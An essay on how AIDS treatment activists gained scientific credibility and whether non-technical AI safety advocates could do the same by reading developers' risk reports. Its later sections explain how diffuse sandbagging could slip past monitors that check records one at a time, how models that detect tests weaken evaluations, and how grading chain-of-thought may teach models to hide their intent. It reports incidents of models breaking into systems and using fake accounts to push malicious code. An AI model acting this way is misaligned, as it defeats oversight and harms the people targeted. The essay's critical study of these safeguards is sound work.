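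It's harder to show that the reform led to better treatment. Drug companies developed the protease inhibitors of 1995 and 1996, and one of them, saquinavir, was already in trials when Clinton signed the law. Harrington has a stronger example in the research on people who stayed well for many years with HIV. TAG promoted this research, and he says it helped scientists discover the additional proteins that HIV uses to enter cells. But by his own dates, NIAID held a workshop on these patients in the summer of 1993, before TAG's forum on them, so activists may have been encouraging work that scientists had already begun.

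## Explanations of why scientists listened, and later patient movements

The best-known explanation of why AIDS researchers began to listen comes from Epstein, a sociologist who interviewed activists, scientists and officials in 1993 and 1994. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes what the activists gained as credibility, meaning the power to win support for a claim, have it accepted as knowledge, and come across as someone who can speak for science. Scientists usually get credibility from their degrees, jobs and past results. The activists had to get it in other ways, and Epstein identifies four tactics they used.

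### Four tactics

The most important reason scientists listened was that activists had learned the language of medical research. Epstein found that once activists could talk comfortably about viral assays or cytokines, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to consider the activists' arguments on the merits.

Activists also spoke for the patients whom the trials needed. Researchers had to enroll enough people and keep them on their assigned pills, and activists persuaded researchers that they knew what patients wanted. Epstein borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's term "obligatory passage point" for a position that others must go through to get what they want. For example, if a researcher plans a trial that bans drugs to prevent pneumonia, activists who publish a list of trials and advise people about joining can warn patients against it. If the researcher drops the ban, the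 activists can recommend the trial. It therefore makes sense for the researcher to consult them before writing the protocol.

"Obligatory" is a little strong, because researchers could still recruit through hospitals and private doctors. Paul Volberding had even filled a placebo trial of the kind that ACT UP said nobody would join. The activists also had reason not to block trials for long, because they wanted the results. Epstein therefore calls the relationship symbiotic. He also points out that activists, people with HIV and trial participants only partly overlapped, so it was never clear how far activists could speak for the other two groups. But activists could help a researcher fill a trial without representing everyone with HIV, as long as enough patients took their advice.

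The third tactic was combining moral arguments with methodological ones. For about 25 years, American debates about research ethics had mostly concerned consent and protecting people from risk. The activists treated a place in a trial as a benefit, and said researchers should offer it fairly to everyone the epidemic affected. With support from some statisticians, they also argued that a trial of one kind of patient couldn't show how a drug would work in others. Researchers had to answer this methodological argument even if they dismissed the moral one as politics, while members of Congress who couldn't follow the methodology could still understand the appeal to fairness. The two arguments can lead to different trial designs, though, because admitting a few dozen women makes a trial fairer but won't show whether the drug works for women.

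Finally, activists took sides in existing scientific disputes, such as whether trials should be pragmatic or fastidious. Epstein acknowledges that cancer researchers had already made many of the changes the activists wanted, and that the activists' victories "depended heavily on the existing balance of forces within biomedicine". If every statistician had favored narrow entry criteria, Jim Eigo and Mark Harrington probably couldn't have broadened them, however well they argued.

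This account fits the events well, but it is based on one movement that succeeded, and largely on the memories of people who took part. It can't show which of the four tactics were necessary. Epstein also warns that medicine is more open to outsiders than most sciences. Trials are especially open because they need patients.

### What kind of experts they were

Collins and Evans (2002), in *Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish two kinds of expertise, starting from the experience of sociologists like themselves. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a science with its practitioners and ask good questions, which a sociologist may gain by spending years among physicists. Contributory expertise is the ability to add to the science itself, as the physicists do.

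People can have knowledge that scientists need without being able to speak the scientists' language. Radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and government scientists needed that knowledge to give sound advice. But the farmers didn't speak the scientists' language, and the scientists made little effort to learn from them. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the farms just before the disaster and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the owners' right to a say, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge.

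Having HIV likewise gave people a strong claim to a say in how researchers ran trials, but it didn't teach them statistics. Many patients did have something like the farmers' knowledge, because they knew which trial rules participants would break and why. But according to Collins and Evans, AIDS activists got into the scientific discussion only after they learned its language.

The activists' kind of expertise varied by subject. In immunology they had interactional expertise at most, since they could question Fauci about lymph nodes but scientists did the experiments. In trial design they came closer to contributory expertise. Patients in New York had helped run trials, and Rebecca Smith had co-authored a report with statisticians. The two kinds of expertise are also harder to separate in trial design, because a protocol is a document, and someone who can explain what is wrong with one of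 its rules and propose a better one has done part of the designer's work. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, accept that the two kinds blur when a practice is itself a matter of language.

Collins and colleagues describe the activists as a rare case of "full cultural merger" between scientists and people with no scientific background. They argue that in most cases scientists should instead spend enough time with farmers or patients to understand what they know. This asks less of the outsiders, but it works only if scientists already think the outsiders know something useful, and few AIDS researchers thought so in 1987. By 1990 the leading activists accepted controlled trials, and the changes they won mostly concerned who could join and what other drugs participants could take. Collins and colleagues are therefore misleading when they credit the activists with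 proposing new protocols "in place of the double-blind tests".

### Protest, social advantage and officials' interests

A simpler explanation is that researchers gave in to pressure. The demonstrations at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people, and officials knew that the activists they met with could call more protests. Collins and colleagues grant that protest may have made scientists look at the activists' claims, but doubt that it would have changed established practice without technical knowledge. Epstein has disagreed with attempts to separate protest from technical knowledge. Paremoer (2018), in *Situating Expertise*, quotes his view that ACT UP was effective partly because of its "hybridity", its combination of reasoned technical argument with outrageous speech and theater.

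The events of 1989 and 1990 suggest that protest mattered more than knowledge for getting activists into scientists' meetings, and that knowledge mattered more once they were there. Susan Ellenberg invited statisticians to discuss ACT UP's Research Agenda because she found sense in it, and nobody had threatened her. But NIAID gave activists seats on the ACTG's committees only after another year of pressure, although many of its researchers had already heard their arguments by then.

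In 1992, support groups for Lyme disease patients changed the program of an international conference through pressure alone. The organizers had rejected several presentations, but put them back at the last minute because the groups demanded it. This made at least one scientist think less of the patients. A member of the program committee, whom nobody had consulted, told *Science* that "nonscience doesn't belong at a scientific meeting".

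Social advantage also helped the activists. Epstein notes that the leading treatment activists, like most of the researchers, tended to be white, middle-class, well-educated men, and that they could use that background to gain a new kind of credibility. Other activists resented these men's easier access to officials. Advantage probably explains why gay men were the first patients to gain influence, rather than, for example, people who injected drugs, but it can't explain why researchers changed their minds, because the same men were just as white and well educated in 1987, when few researchers listened.

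Officials had their own reasons to cooperate. Fauci told Epstein that NIAID needed activists to learn "what would play in Peoria", meaning what ordinary patients would accept. This is the obligatory passage point as officials saw it. But if officials had only wanted advice, they could have stopped at an advisory group, which was all NIAID offered at first. The activists also had to want a deal. Harrington said it had been clear from the start that "we can do business", Margaret Thatcher's verdict on Mikhail Gorbachev. Some movements can't take this attitude. Animal rights activists, for example, mostly refuse to deal with medical researchers.

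None of these explanations works well alone. Researchers had trials they could not fill and would have had to deal with patients somehow. Protest made ACT UP hard to ignore, and what its members had learned about clinical trials gave researchers a reason to keep talking to them.

### The gap inside the movement

As the treatment activists became experts, other members of ACT UP became laypeople by comparison. Gilbert Elbaz, who wrote a dissertation on ACT UP/New York, called the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The glossary and the teach-ins were supposed to narrow the gap, but few people could give the work as many hours as Eigo or Harrington did. When eight activists asked the FDA in 1994 not to invite an early application for saquinavir, most people with HIV could not check the argument about dosage and had to decide whether to trust the people making it.

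Epstein thought activists were torn over who should influence the research. They had demanded a say for patients in general, but some wondered whether drugs would come faster if people left the science to experts, who now included a few self-taught activists. He found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the activists who worked with them, but these activists did have more faith in controlled trials than before and expected more from drug companies than from alternative therapies. The evidence or their contact with researchers might have changed their minds, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

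The activists' position was also insecure. Epstein compares it to that of clergy who advise doctors and can comment on their work but never control it. Such a role can grow, or it can be what remains of a disappearing influence.

In San Francisco, the tension helped break up the local ACT UP chapter in September 1990. One longtime activist blamed meetings that had grown to more than 300 people after the international AIDS conference, according to the Bay Area Reporter. POZ's *The Boys in the Band* describes an argument among members over whether to prioritize treatment or root causes of the epidemic such as racism and sexism. The treatment activists left and formed ACT UP/Golden Gate.

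### The breast cancer course

Breast cancer patients were among the first to copy the AIDS activists. More than 180 groups formed the National Breast Cancer Coalition in 1991, and one breast cancer activist met the staff of *AIDS Treatment News* to learn how drug development and regulation worked.

The coalition taught science much more formally than ACT UP had. Kay Dickersin, who had been diagnosed with breast cancer in 1986, had a master's degree in cell biology and was completing a doctorate in epidemiology. In The Cancer Letter's *How NBCC started Project LEAD to teach science to breast cancer patients* (2023), she recalls that scientists, including future NIH director Francis Collins, taught the board epidemiology, biostatistics and basic science. Pat Barr, a lawyer and patient, said they should offer the lessons elsewhere. The first course, called Project LEAD, took place in 1995.

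*Development and implementation of a science training course for breast cancer activists* (2001) describes a five-day course that NBCC offered four times a year in different cities. NBCC now runs a six-day version once a year, with the next session in July 2027. It covers cancer biology, genetics, epidemiology, research design and advocacy. According to an undated presentation on the website of AHRQ, a US health research agency, more than 2,000 people had graduated from 74 courses, far more than were ever in ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee.

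Dickersin wanted students to know enough to sit on a review board without being "snowed", rather than to become "mini-scientists". The hardest lesson was about mammograms. Many students had campaigned for vans to bring screening to their communities, and then studies suggested that screening might not be as effective as they had assumed. The teachers spent a lot of time on what a screening test can and can't show. AIDS activists learned a similar lesson about CD4 counts, but they learned it from disappointing trials, after years of campaigning for faster approval.

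Dickersin hoped to interest the course's students in research questions, but The Cancer Letter reports that they crowded around the visiting doctors to ask about their own treatment. The AIDS activists had started with the same kind of question and gone on to learn the science behind it.

The coalition's biggest success came before the course existed. CDMRP's *Consumer Involvement*, from the Defense Department office that runs the program, traces its breast cancer research money to a 1992 lobbying campaign, which the coalition led. Rich and Andejeski (1998) report that Congress had provided more than $878 million, which had paid for about 1,800 grants. The program also gave patients' advocates seats on the panels that review proposals. Members of the coalition's board may have had some science lessons by 1992, but pressure rather than expertise seems to have won both the money and the seats,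 and the course then prepared people to serve on the panels.

It's less clear how much difference advocates make in peer review. *Fostering Innovation Through Peer Review* explains that the program asks them to judge how much a project could matter to patients. They aren't expected to evaluate the research strategy, but can comment on the rest of the proposal as far as they feel able. *Researchers Patients and Stakeholders* cites surveys by several funders in which scientists and patients generally valued this arrangement, even when lay reviewers had only a limited effect on the final scores. AIDS activists had much less formal training, but they argued about trial design itself, and some designs changed.

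### Patients who convinced each other

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors knew little more than patients did about how to treat the disease. In *Whose Advice is Credible?*, Au and Eyal examined four months of posts on a large online forum for people who had caught the virus. Some members without credentials gave advice that others trusted, even though the science was unsettled. Some people with long COVID, whose symptoms lasted for months, also surveyed other patients, which brought them closer to contributory expertise.

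The treatment activists had to convince both patients and scientists, so one group might catch a mistake that the other missed. The forum's members had to be credible only to one another, and patients who listen only to each other can be persuasive but badly wrong.

Michael Bellefountaine and David Pasquarelli, two friends from Florida, became the best-known members of ACT UP's San Francisco chapter, which the treatment activists had left. GayToday's *ACT UP Dissidents Emerge in San Francisco & Hollywood* reports that the chapter claimed HIV did not cause AIDS and AIDS drugs were killing people. ACT UP/Golden Gate changed its name to Survive AIDS to avoid being confused with the chapter. Pasquarelli had tested positive for HIV in 1995. The Advocate's *San Francisco AIDS denialist David Pasquarelli dies* (2004) reports that he died of AIDS-related complications at 36.

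In some ways these activists resembled the Treatment and Data Committee. They distrusted officials, at least one of them had the virus, and they sided with some credentialed scientists against others. GayToday lists the scientists they relied on: Kary Mullis, a Nobel laureate in chemistry; Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley professor; and David Rasnick, who had worked on protease inhibitors. In 1987 Project Inform had told its readers to ask about a researcher's reputation, but asking that would not have given them a reason to distrust these three.

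One difference was how much experts disagreed in the disputes they joined. When activists argued for broader entry criteria, leading statisticians agreed with them. By the late 1990s, hardly any AIDS researchers doubted that HIV caused the disease. Collins and Evans call the ability to tell when experts have settled a question "discrimination." People do this mostly with social knowledge, such as whether a scientist still has colleagues' respect or has a record of unreliable claims. Somebody who thinks the whole profession is corrupt can't use this evidence. But deferring to the majority isn't a safe rule, since most AIDS researchers in 1987 would have defended strict entry criteria.

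It probably mattered more that the treatment activists spent time with people who could tell them they were wrong. David Byar explained to them why trials sometimes needed placebos, and Douglas Richman thought Harrington's first lecture was worse than a medical student's. Unlike Bellefountaine, they also needed researchers' cooperation, so they had a reason to drop arguments that failed. In California Healthline's *AIDS Activists Target 'Renegade' Group*, Bellefountaine dismisses his opponents as part of the "AIDS industry" and says they had called protease inhibitors "the cure". He had a point that "the cure" was an exaggeration, since the drugs control HIV without curing it. But in the ritonavir trial fewer people had died on the drug than on placebo, and anyone who said that AIDS drugs were killing people had to explain that result.

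Scientific training was no guarantee against this error, since Joseph Sonnabend, a microbiologist, had made it too.

### Treatment literacy in South Africa

AIDS denial did far more harm once a government took it up. Around 1999, the year he became South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki read a newspaper article in which a magistrate with no medical training argued against antiretroviral drugs. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* traces the article's arguments to American denialists. Mbeki then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether the drugs were safe, when a fifth of the country's pregnant women had the virus. Collins and colleagues point out that the scientists who agreed with him could no longer publish their case in regular journals, though anyone could still find it on the internet. His government withheld drugs that would have prevented many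 babies from being born with HIV.

The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), which began in 1998, fought this policy partly by teaching science. *The End of the Beginning?* describes public education about antiretroviral drugs as one of TAC's first tasks, which was hard because the recommended combinations kept changing. The program, which TAC called treatment literacy, taught people, many with little formal education, how HIV and the drugs worked, what treatments existed, why they cost so much, and how to campaign for them. *Prevention literacy* finds that TAC developed the idea with groups in India, Thailand and Brazil.

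ACT UP began by attacking the way scientists worked, while TAC defended the scientific consensus against its own government. Researchers had less reason to resist TAC, so its case is weaker evidence of how outsiders win over hostile experts, but better evidence on whether people need a privileged background to learn the science. Paremoer describes many TAC members as "highly skilled" interactional experts.

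Activists in South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) also helped produce evidence. Drug companies said that patients in poor countries couldn't benefit from antiretrovirals even at lower prices, because health services there were too weak. In May 2001 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières began giving a standard combination of these drugs to people with advanced HIV disease at three clinics in Khayelitsha, a poor township near Cape Town. TAC volunteers explained the drugs, prepared people for treatment and supported them during it, and patients met in groups every two weeks. The program tested whether people in a place like Khayelitsha would take the pills reliably and keep the virus suppressed, and by 2003 or 2004 it had shown that they would. Because everyone in the program got the drugs, it couldn't show whether they worked better than an alternative, but trials elsewhere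 had already answered that question.

Paremoer quotes Herman Reuter, one of the charity's doctors, who credited TAC with getting 91 to 95 percent of patients to keep to their treatment. Reuter was praising an ally, and the program had no comparison group without volunteers, so nobody can say how much TAC contributed. But the doctors depended on the activists, much as Epstein says American researchers did, because the program needed patients who trusted it and stayed.

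TAC also went to court. *Stakeholders' experiences in implementation of rapid changes* reports that a court ordered the government in December 2001 to develop a national program to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, that the government lost its appeal in 2002, and that a plan for treating people with HIV followed in 2003. Paremoer says the results from Khayelitsha informed that plan. The lawsuit also depended on scientific evidence, which TAC had to use to convince judges because the government had refused to accept it.

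TAC's members then joined the national AIDS council, where there was again a gap between lay experts and everyone else. Paremoer finds that the most influential civil society representatives were those who knew the science, had more money, understood how government worked, or had contacts among experts, and that others resented their influence. She also criticizes the council's four national plans for treating activists mainly as cheap or unpaid health workers. Many of the people who cared for patients at home had learned the science through TAC's campaigns, but the plans leave out both this history and how small and irregular the carers' pay was.

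## Could AI safety advocates without technical training do the same?

The South African activists taught science that researchers had mostly settled. AI safety advocates have to learn a science that changes within months, and AI companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves. Even so, learning the material is probably easier than gaining access and influence. The treatment activists could read trial plans, and researchers needed the patients they spoke for. AI safety advocates can see less of developers' work and have less that developers need.

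Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some AI safety activists want to follow the climate movement and build broad public support. The Treatment and Data Committee is a better model for the narrower job of questioning developers' evidence well enough that researchers feel they have to answer.

### What advocates would have to learn

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text in a huge dataset, then trains it further by rewarding responses that people or other AI models rate highly. Nobody programs the resulting behavior directly, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it will do. Safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Rewarding good behavior may not remove such aims, because a model could learn to behave well only when someone seems to be checking.

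Developers call their tests evaluations. Suppose a developer puts a model through 1,000 situations in which it could do something harmful, and it never does. If the true rate of harmful behavior is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)^1000

The chance of a clean result is still about 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent, so by the usual 5 percent standard, the clean result rules out only rates above about 0.3 percent. At that rate, the model could still do harm about 3,000 times in a million similar situations in real use. Anyone who had learned why trial 155 was too small to settle the value of ddC would recognize the problem.

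The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Patients in the first AZT trial tasted their capsules to find out which group they were in, and a model that can detect a test creates a similar problem. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't fix that problem.

Advocates would also need to read risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a 186-page one in August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that automates research as "low", but less confidently than before, because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress.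 Advocates would therefore have to keep learning, since knowing those tests well in February would no longer have been enough by August.

Some of the report needs little technical knowledge. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes eleven months when Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology weren't running on exchanges between its models and hired contractors. A reader only has to know what the filters were for to ask why nobody noticed.

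### Whether they could learn it

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit in London, has run online AI safety courses since 2022, including one on governance for people without a technical background. Courses like this can cover the basics much faster than Iris Long's study group did. But a count of graduates, such as the 2,000 from the breast cancer course, doesn't measure how many could find the weak point in a developer's argument.

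Beginners can spot some of the weak points in a safety claim. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, criticized the survey's sample size, the lack of detail in its questions and the way it framed them. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. Project Inform had also taught people with HIV to check sample size, telling them in 1987 to ask how many people a study included.

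Learners can also test themselves against METR's reviews by reading a risk report, writing down their objections, and then checking which ones METR shared and which it had good reason to leave out. Few of the treatment activists had anything so convenient. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong forum post about an earlier report, urged the wider AI safety community to regularly read these documents and say where it disagreed. Another post there, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covers only the misalignment argument in the August report because Anthropic had set out the other two threats less formally.

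AI tutors make the early reading much easier. Mark Harrington had to write his own glossary, and Brenda Lein had to read her first stack of papers about ten times. A beginner today can paste a page of a risk report into a chatbot, get every term explained in minutes, and keep asking questions without embarrassment.

The chatbot will also write a fluent objection for an advocate who doesn't understand it, and a researcher's first follow-up question would expose that lack of understanding. Harrington made mistakes too, but researchers such as Douglas Richman pointed them out, which a chatbot may be too agreeable to do. Asking Claude to check a report on Claude's safety also creates a conflict of interest, and Anthropic has already included Claude's review of the misalignment argument in the report. Advocates could reduce these risks by using a rival company's model, checking its answers against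 the original pages, and explaining the argument without help to a skeptical meeting, as Jim Eigo and Long had to do on Mondays.

### Campaigners who got an answer

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns on AI safety, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. In October 2026, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied publicly and at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's list included the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research, its dropping of a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. He also cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration rather than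 misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

Amodei called himself "a fan of the investigative work you've done" and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the bill and one public remark better. He defended the company's other actions, disagreed with the overall criticism, and gave his own list of sacrifices the company had made for safety. Calvin had compared what the company said with what it did, which is closer to David Kirschenbaum's work with boxes of government records than to Harrington's work on immunology. The exchange shows that a campaigner can get a developer's attention without arguing about machine learning, but not that a campaigner can change how a developer tests its models.

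Other campaigners are harder to count as examples. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, as a Dutch entrepreneur, and the leader of its American group, Holly Elmore, as a former animal welfare activist. Its British leader, Joseph Miller, is an AI safety researcher. ControlAI persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction, but the group grew out of an AI startup, so it had access to technical people. The members who signed were also only agreeing that a danger exists, which is a smaller step than redesigning a test.

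### Reading one claim as the committee read a protocol

The treatment activists asked the reason for each rule in a protocol, and readers can question a claim in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* the same way. In Claim 5.1, the company argues that its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from certain kinds of misbehavior by models its own staff are using. The claim covers only "reversible threats other than diffuse sandbagging", and only misalignment that is already known or limited to particular contexts.

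A reader might first ask why the threats have to be reversible. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning an automated system examines a record of a model's actions afterward. This can limit the damage only if someone can still undo it. Anthropic makes a separate claim about threats that nobody could undo. For that claim, the reader would look for safeguards that act beforehand, such as reviews of the model's code, or sandboxes that confine it to a sealed-off computer system.

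A model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it can. If it did slightly poor work across thousands of safety experiments, no single record would look suspicious, so a monitor that checks records one at a time would probably miss the pattern. That would explain why Anthropic treats this diffuse sandbagging separately.

The restriction to known or context-dependent misalignment matters most. If a model had a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So the company has less confidence in its safeguards where people would most need them, and its conclusion depends heavily on a separate claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist.

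Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of the models' behavior. It judges that two of these arguments make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness.

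Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes three checks, each of which would catch a misaligned model half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the checks fail independently, a misaligned model would pass all three one time in eight, so the odds fall to 1 to 32, or about 3 percent. But if the model can detect tests, and all three checks fail together for that reason, it would pass half the time, and the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

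To judge how well the monitoring works, the reader would then need to know what bad behavior Anthropic used to test its monitors, how much of it the monitors caught, and how much of the models' work they covered. The table of contents of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives some reason for doubt, since it lists among the problems Anthropic disclosed an instance in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. But a full answer would need examples of what the monitors caught and missed.

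### What METR saw that the public didn't

METR had some of those examples. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the same argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

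A careful lay reader could have worked out part of this alone, because the public claim structure shows how much depends on tests that a model might detect. But that reader couldn't have discovered that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. Jurkovic and colleagues read a fuller document for their review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight", and didn't run the models or visit the company. Their technical background must have helped them judge it, but for the finding about monitoring, access to the document probably mattered more than their training.

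METR has had much more access for other work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use internal models and read the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers.

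Such redactions put AI safety advocates in an awkward position. When a drug company hid trial results, AIDS activists could demand them without worrying that publication would make the disease worse. Many AI safety advocates want AI development to slow down, so they have a reason to accept Anthropic's explanation even though the redactions prevent them from checking the conclusion.

Giving outsiders access can lead a company to find problems before the outsiders start work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 records had found three incidents in which Claude entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched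 about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies. It doesn't take the companies' money but does use their models for free, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties couldn't legally audit a company. These are good reasons to want other reviewers as well. Still, METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. A reviewer under Anthropic's control would probably have avoided them, though nobody can say what a reviewer with fewer ties would have found.

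### Protocols, safety frameworks and the new laws

Activists could read in a trial protocol what researchers planned to do and ask for changes before patients enrolled. AI developers publish two documents that resemble a protocol. A developer uses a safety framework to set out which tests and safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. It uses a system card to describe a model and the results of its tests, usually on the day it releases the model. By then it's too late to object to the design of the tests. The framework comes first, but it is less specific than a protocol, and the developer can rewrite it. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

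The Freedom of Information Act, which supplied Kirschenbaum's boxes of documents, is of little use for getting records from a private company such as Anthropic. New state laws partly make up for this. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

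These laws give advocates something to hold a developer to, but not full access to its records. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. It also exempts the incident reports from California's public records law, so a modern Kirschenbaum couldn't get them through a records request.

Advocates could ask developers to publish something closer to a protocol before testing a new model, stating which behaviors they will look for, how many tests they will run and what result would make them delay release. Developers could keep the exact questions secret, since a model might otherwise learn them in training. Such a document would reveal much less about how to build a powerful model than the evidence Anthropic redacted, so the company would have less reason to keep it secret.

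### What developers need from advocates

The treatment activists' advice mattered because researchers couldn't finish a trial without willing patients. An AI developer can test its models without advocates' permission. It needs contractors to help train the models, but it pays these workers and could hire others if some refused on safety grounds. It also needs customers, but most of them want a useful product and haven't chosen safety groups to speak for them.

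Local consent is a closer parallel, because developers need land and power for data centers, and residents can object. Transformer's guide to the protest groups cites Data Center Watch's finding of a "sharp escalation" in activism against data centers in the second quarter of 2025. But much of this opposition is environmental, and a developer could satisfy a town's complaints about water and electricity without changing its safety tests.

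Developers have more reason to listen to safety advocates when they want something from lawmakers. Amodei replied to Calvin while Anthropic was under criticism for its draft bill, and he listed the company's support for SB 53 among its costly choices. Safety groups can make a bill easier to defend by approving of it, or harder to defend by objecting. But this pressure works best on a company that wants a reputation for caution. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which it tries to raise industry standards by example. A developer that made no such promise would have less to lose by ignoring Calvin.

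AI safety advocates and developers also have less in common than AIDS activists and researchers had. Activists and researchers both wanted effective drugs, and both needed the trials to produce an answer. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and better evaluations alone would not bring that about. Advocates who mainly want stronger tests have more to offer developers, since a company also benefits from finding a dangerous fault before its customers do.

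### Disputes that outsiders could enter

David Byar and Susan Ellenberg already wanted broader entry criteria when activists started asking for them. AI researchers also disagree with one another, but some of their disputes suit outsiders better than others. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) describes one of the largest, which is about how hard alignment will turn out to be. Its author, a researcher at Anthropic, considers current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Experts disagree widely on the question, and a lay group has little to add until someone finds a way to test the answer.

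A dispute between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is more promising. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Without deciding who is right, advocates can ask both sides what result would distinguish the two explanations and press for an experiment, such as comparing a model's behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in situations that closely resemble ordinary work.

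METR and Anthropic also disagreed about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning line for automated research. Much of the evidence is private. But whether a company should act when it has probably crossed a line, or wait until it is sure, depends partly on who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and engineers have no special authority on that question. AIDS activists raised the same question about how much evidence the FDA should require.

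The closest match to the entry criteria may be the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer also grades it during training, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless whatever it then does, so many safety researchers want developers not to grade it. Mowshowitz's list of problems in the August report includes "exposing the chain of thought reasoning to grading pressure quite a lot". A group of non-specialists could understand this rule in an afternoon and ask every developer before each release whether it had followed it.

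## Must AI safety advocates learn the science to be heard?

Only a few dozen members of ACT UP/New York studied drug trials closely, and the hundreds at its Monday meetings relied on them. AI safety campaigners disagree about whether they need even that many. Some think lawmakers will ignore advocates who can't argue the details, or that industry lobbyists will beat them when the rules are written. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, passionate people who misunderstood the subject would overwhelm everyone else. His example was the argument over how much water data centers use.

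Others think public pressure is enough, because the field already has scientists who can explain the danger. John Sherman, who spent decades in television, now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that editing video is "about as technical as I get". He wants campaigners to seek out people who worry about their children, their jobs or a nearby data center. There are plenty of them. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26 percent of American voters feel positive about AI and 46 percent negative. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, lists five things a movement needs: a grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political opening. Technical knowledge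 isn't on the list, but the list is about how movements grow and barely covers what they need once an official agrees to meet them.

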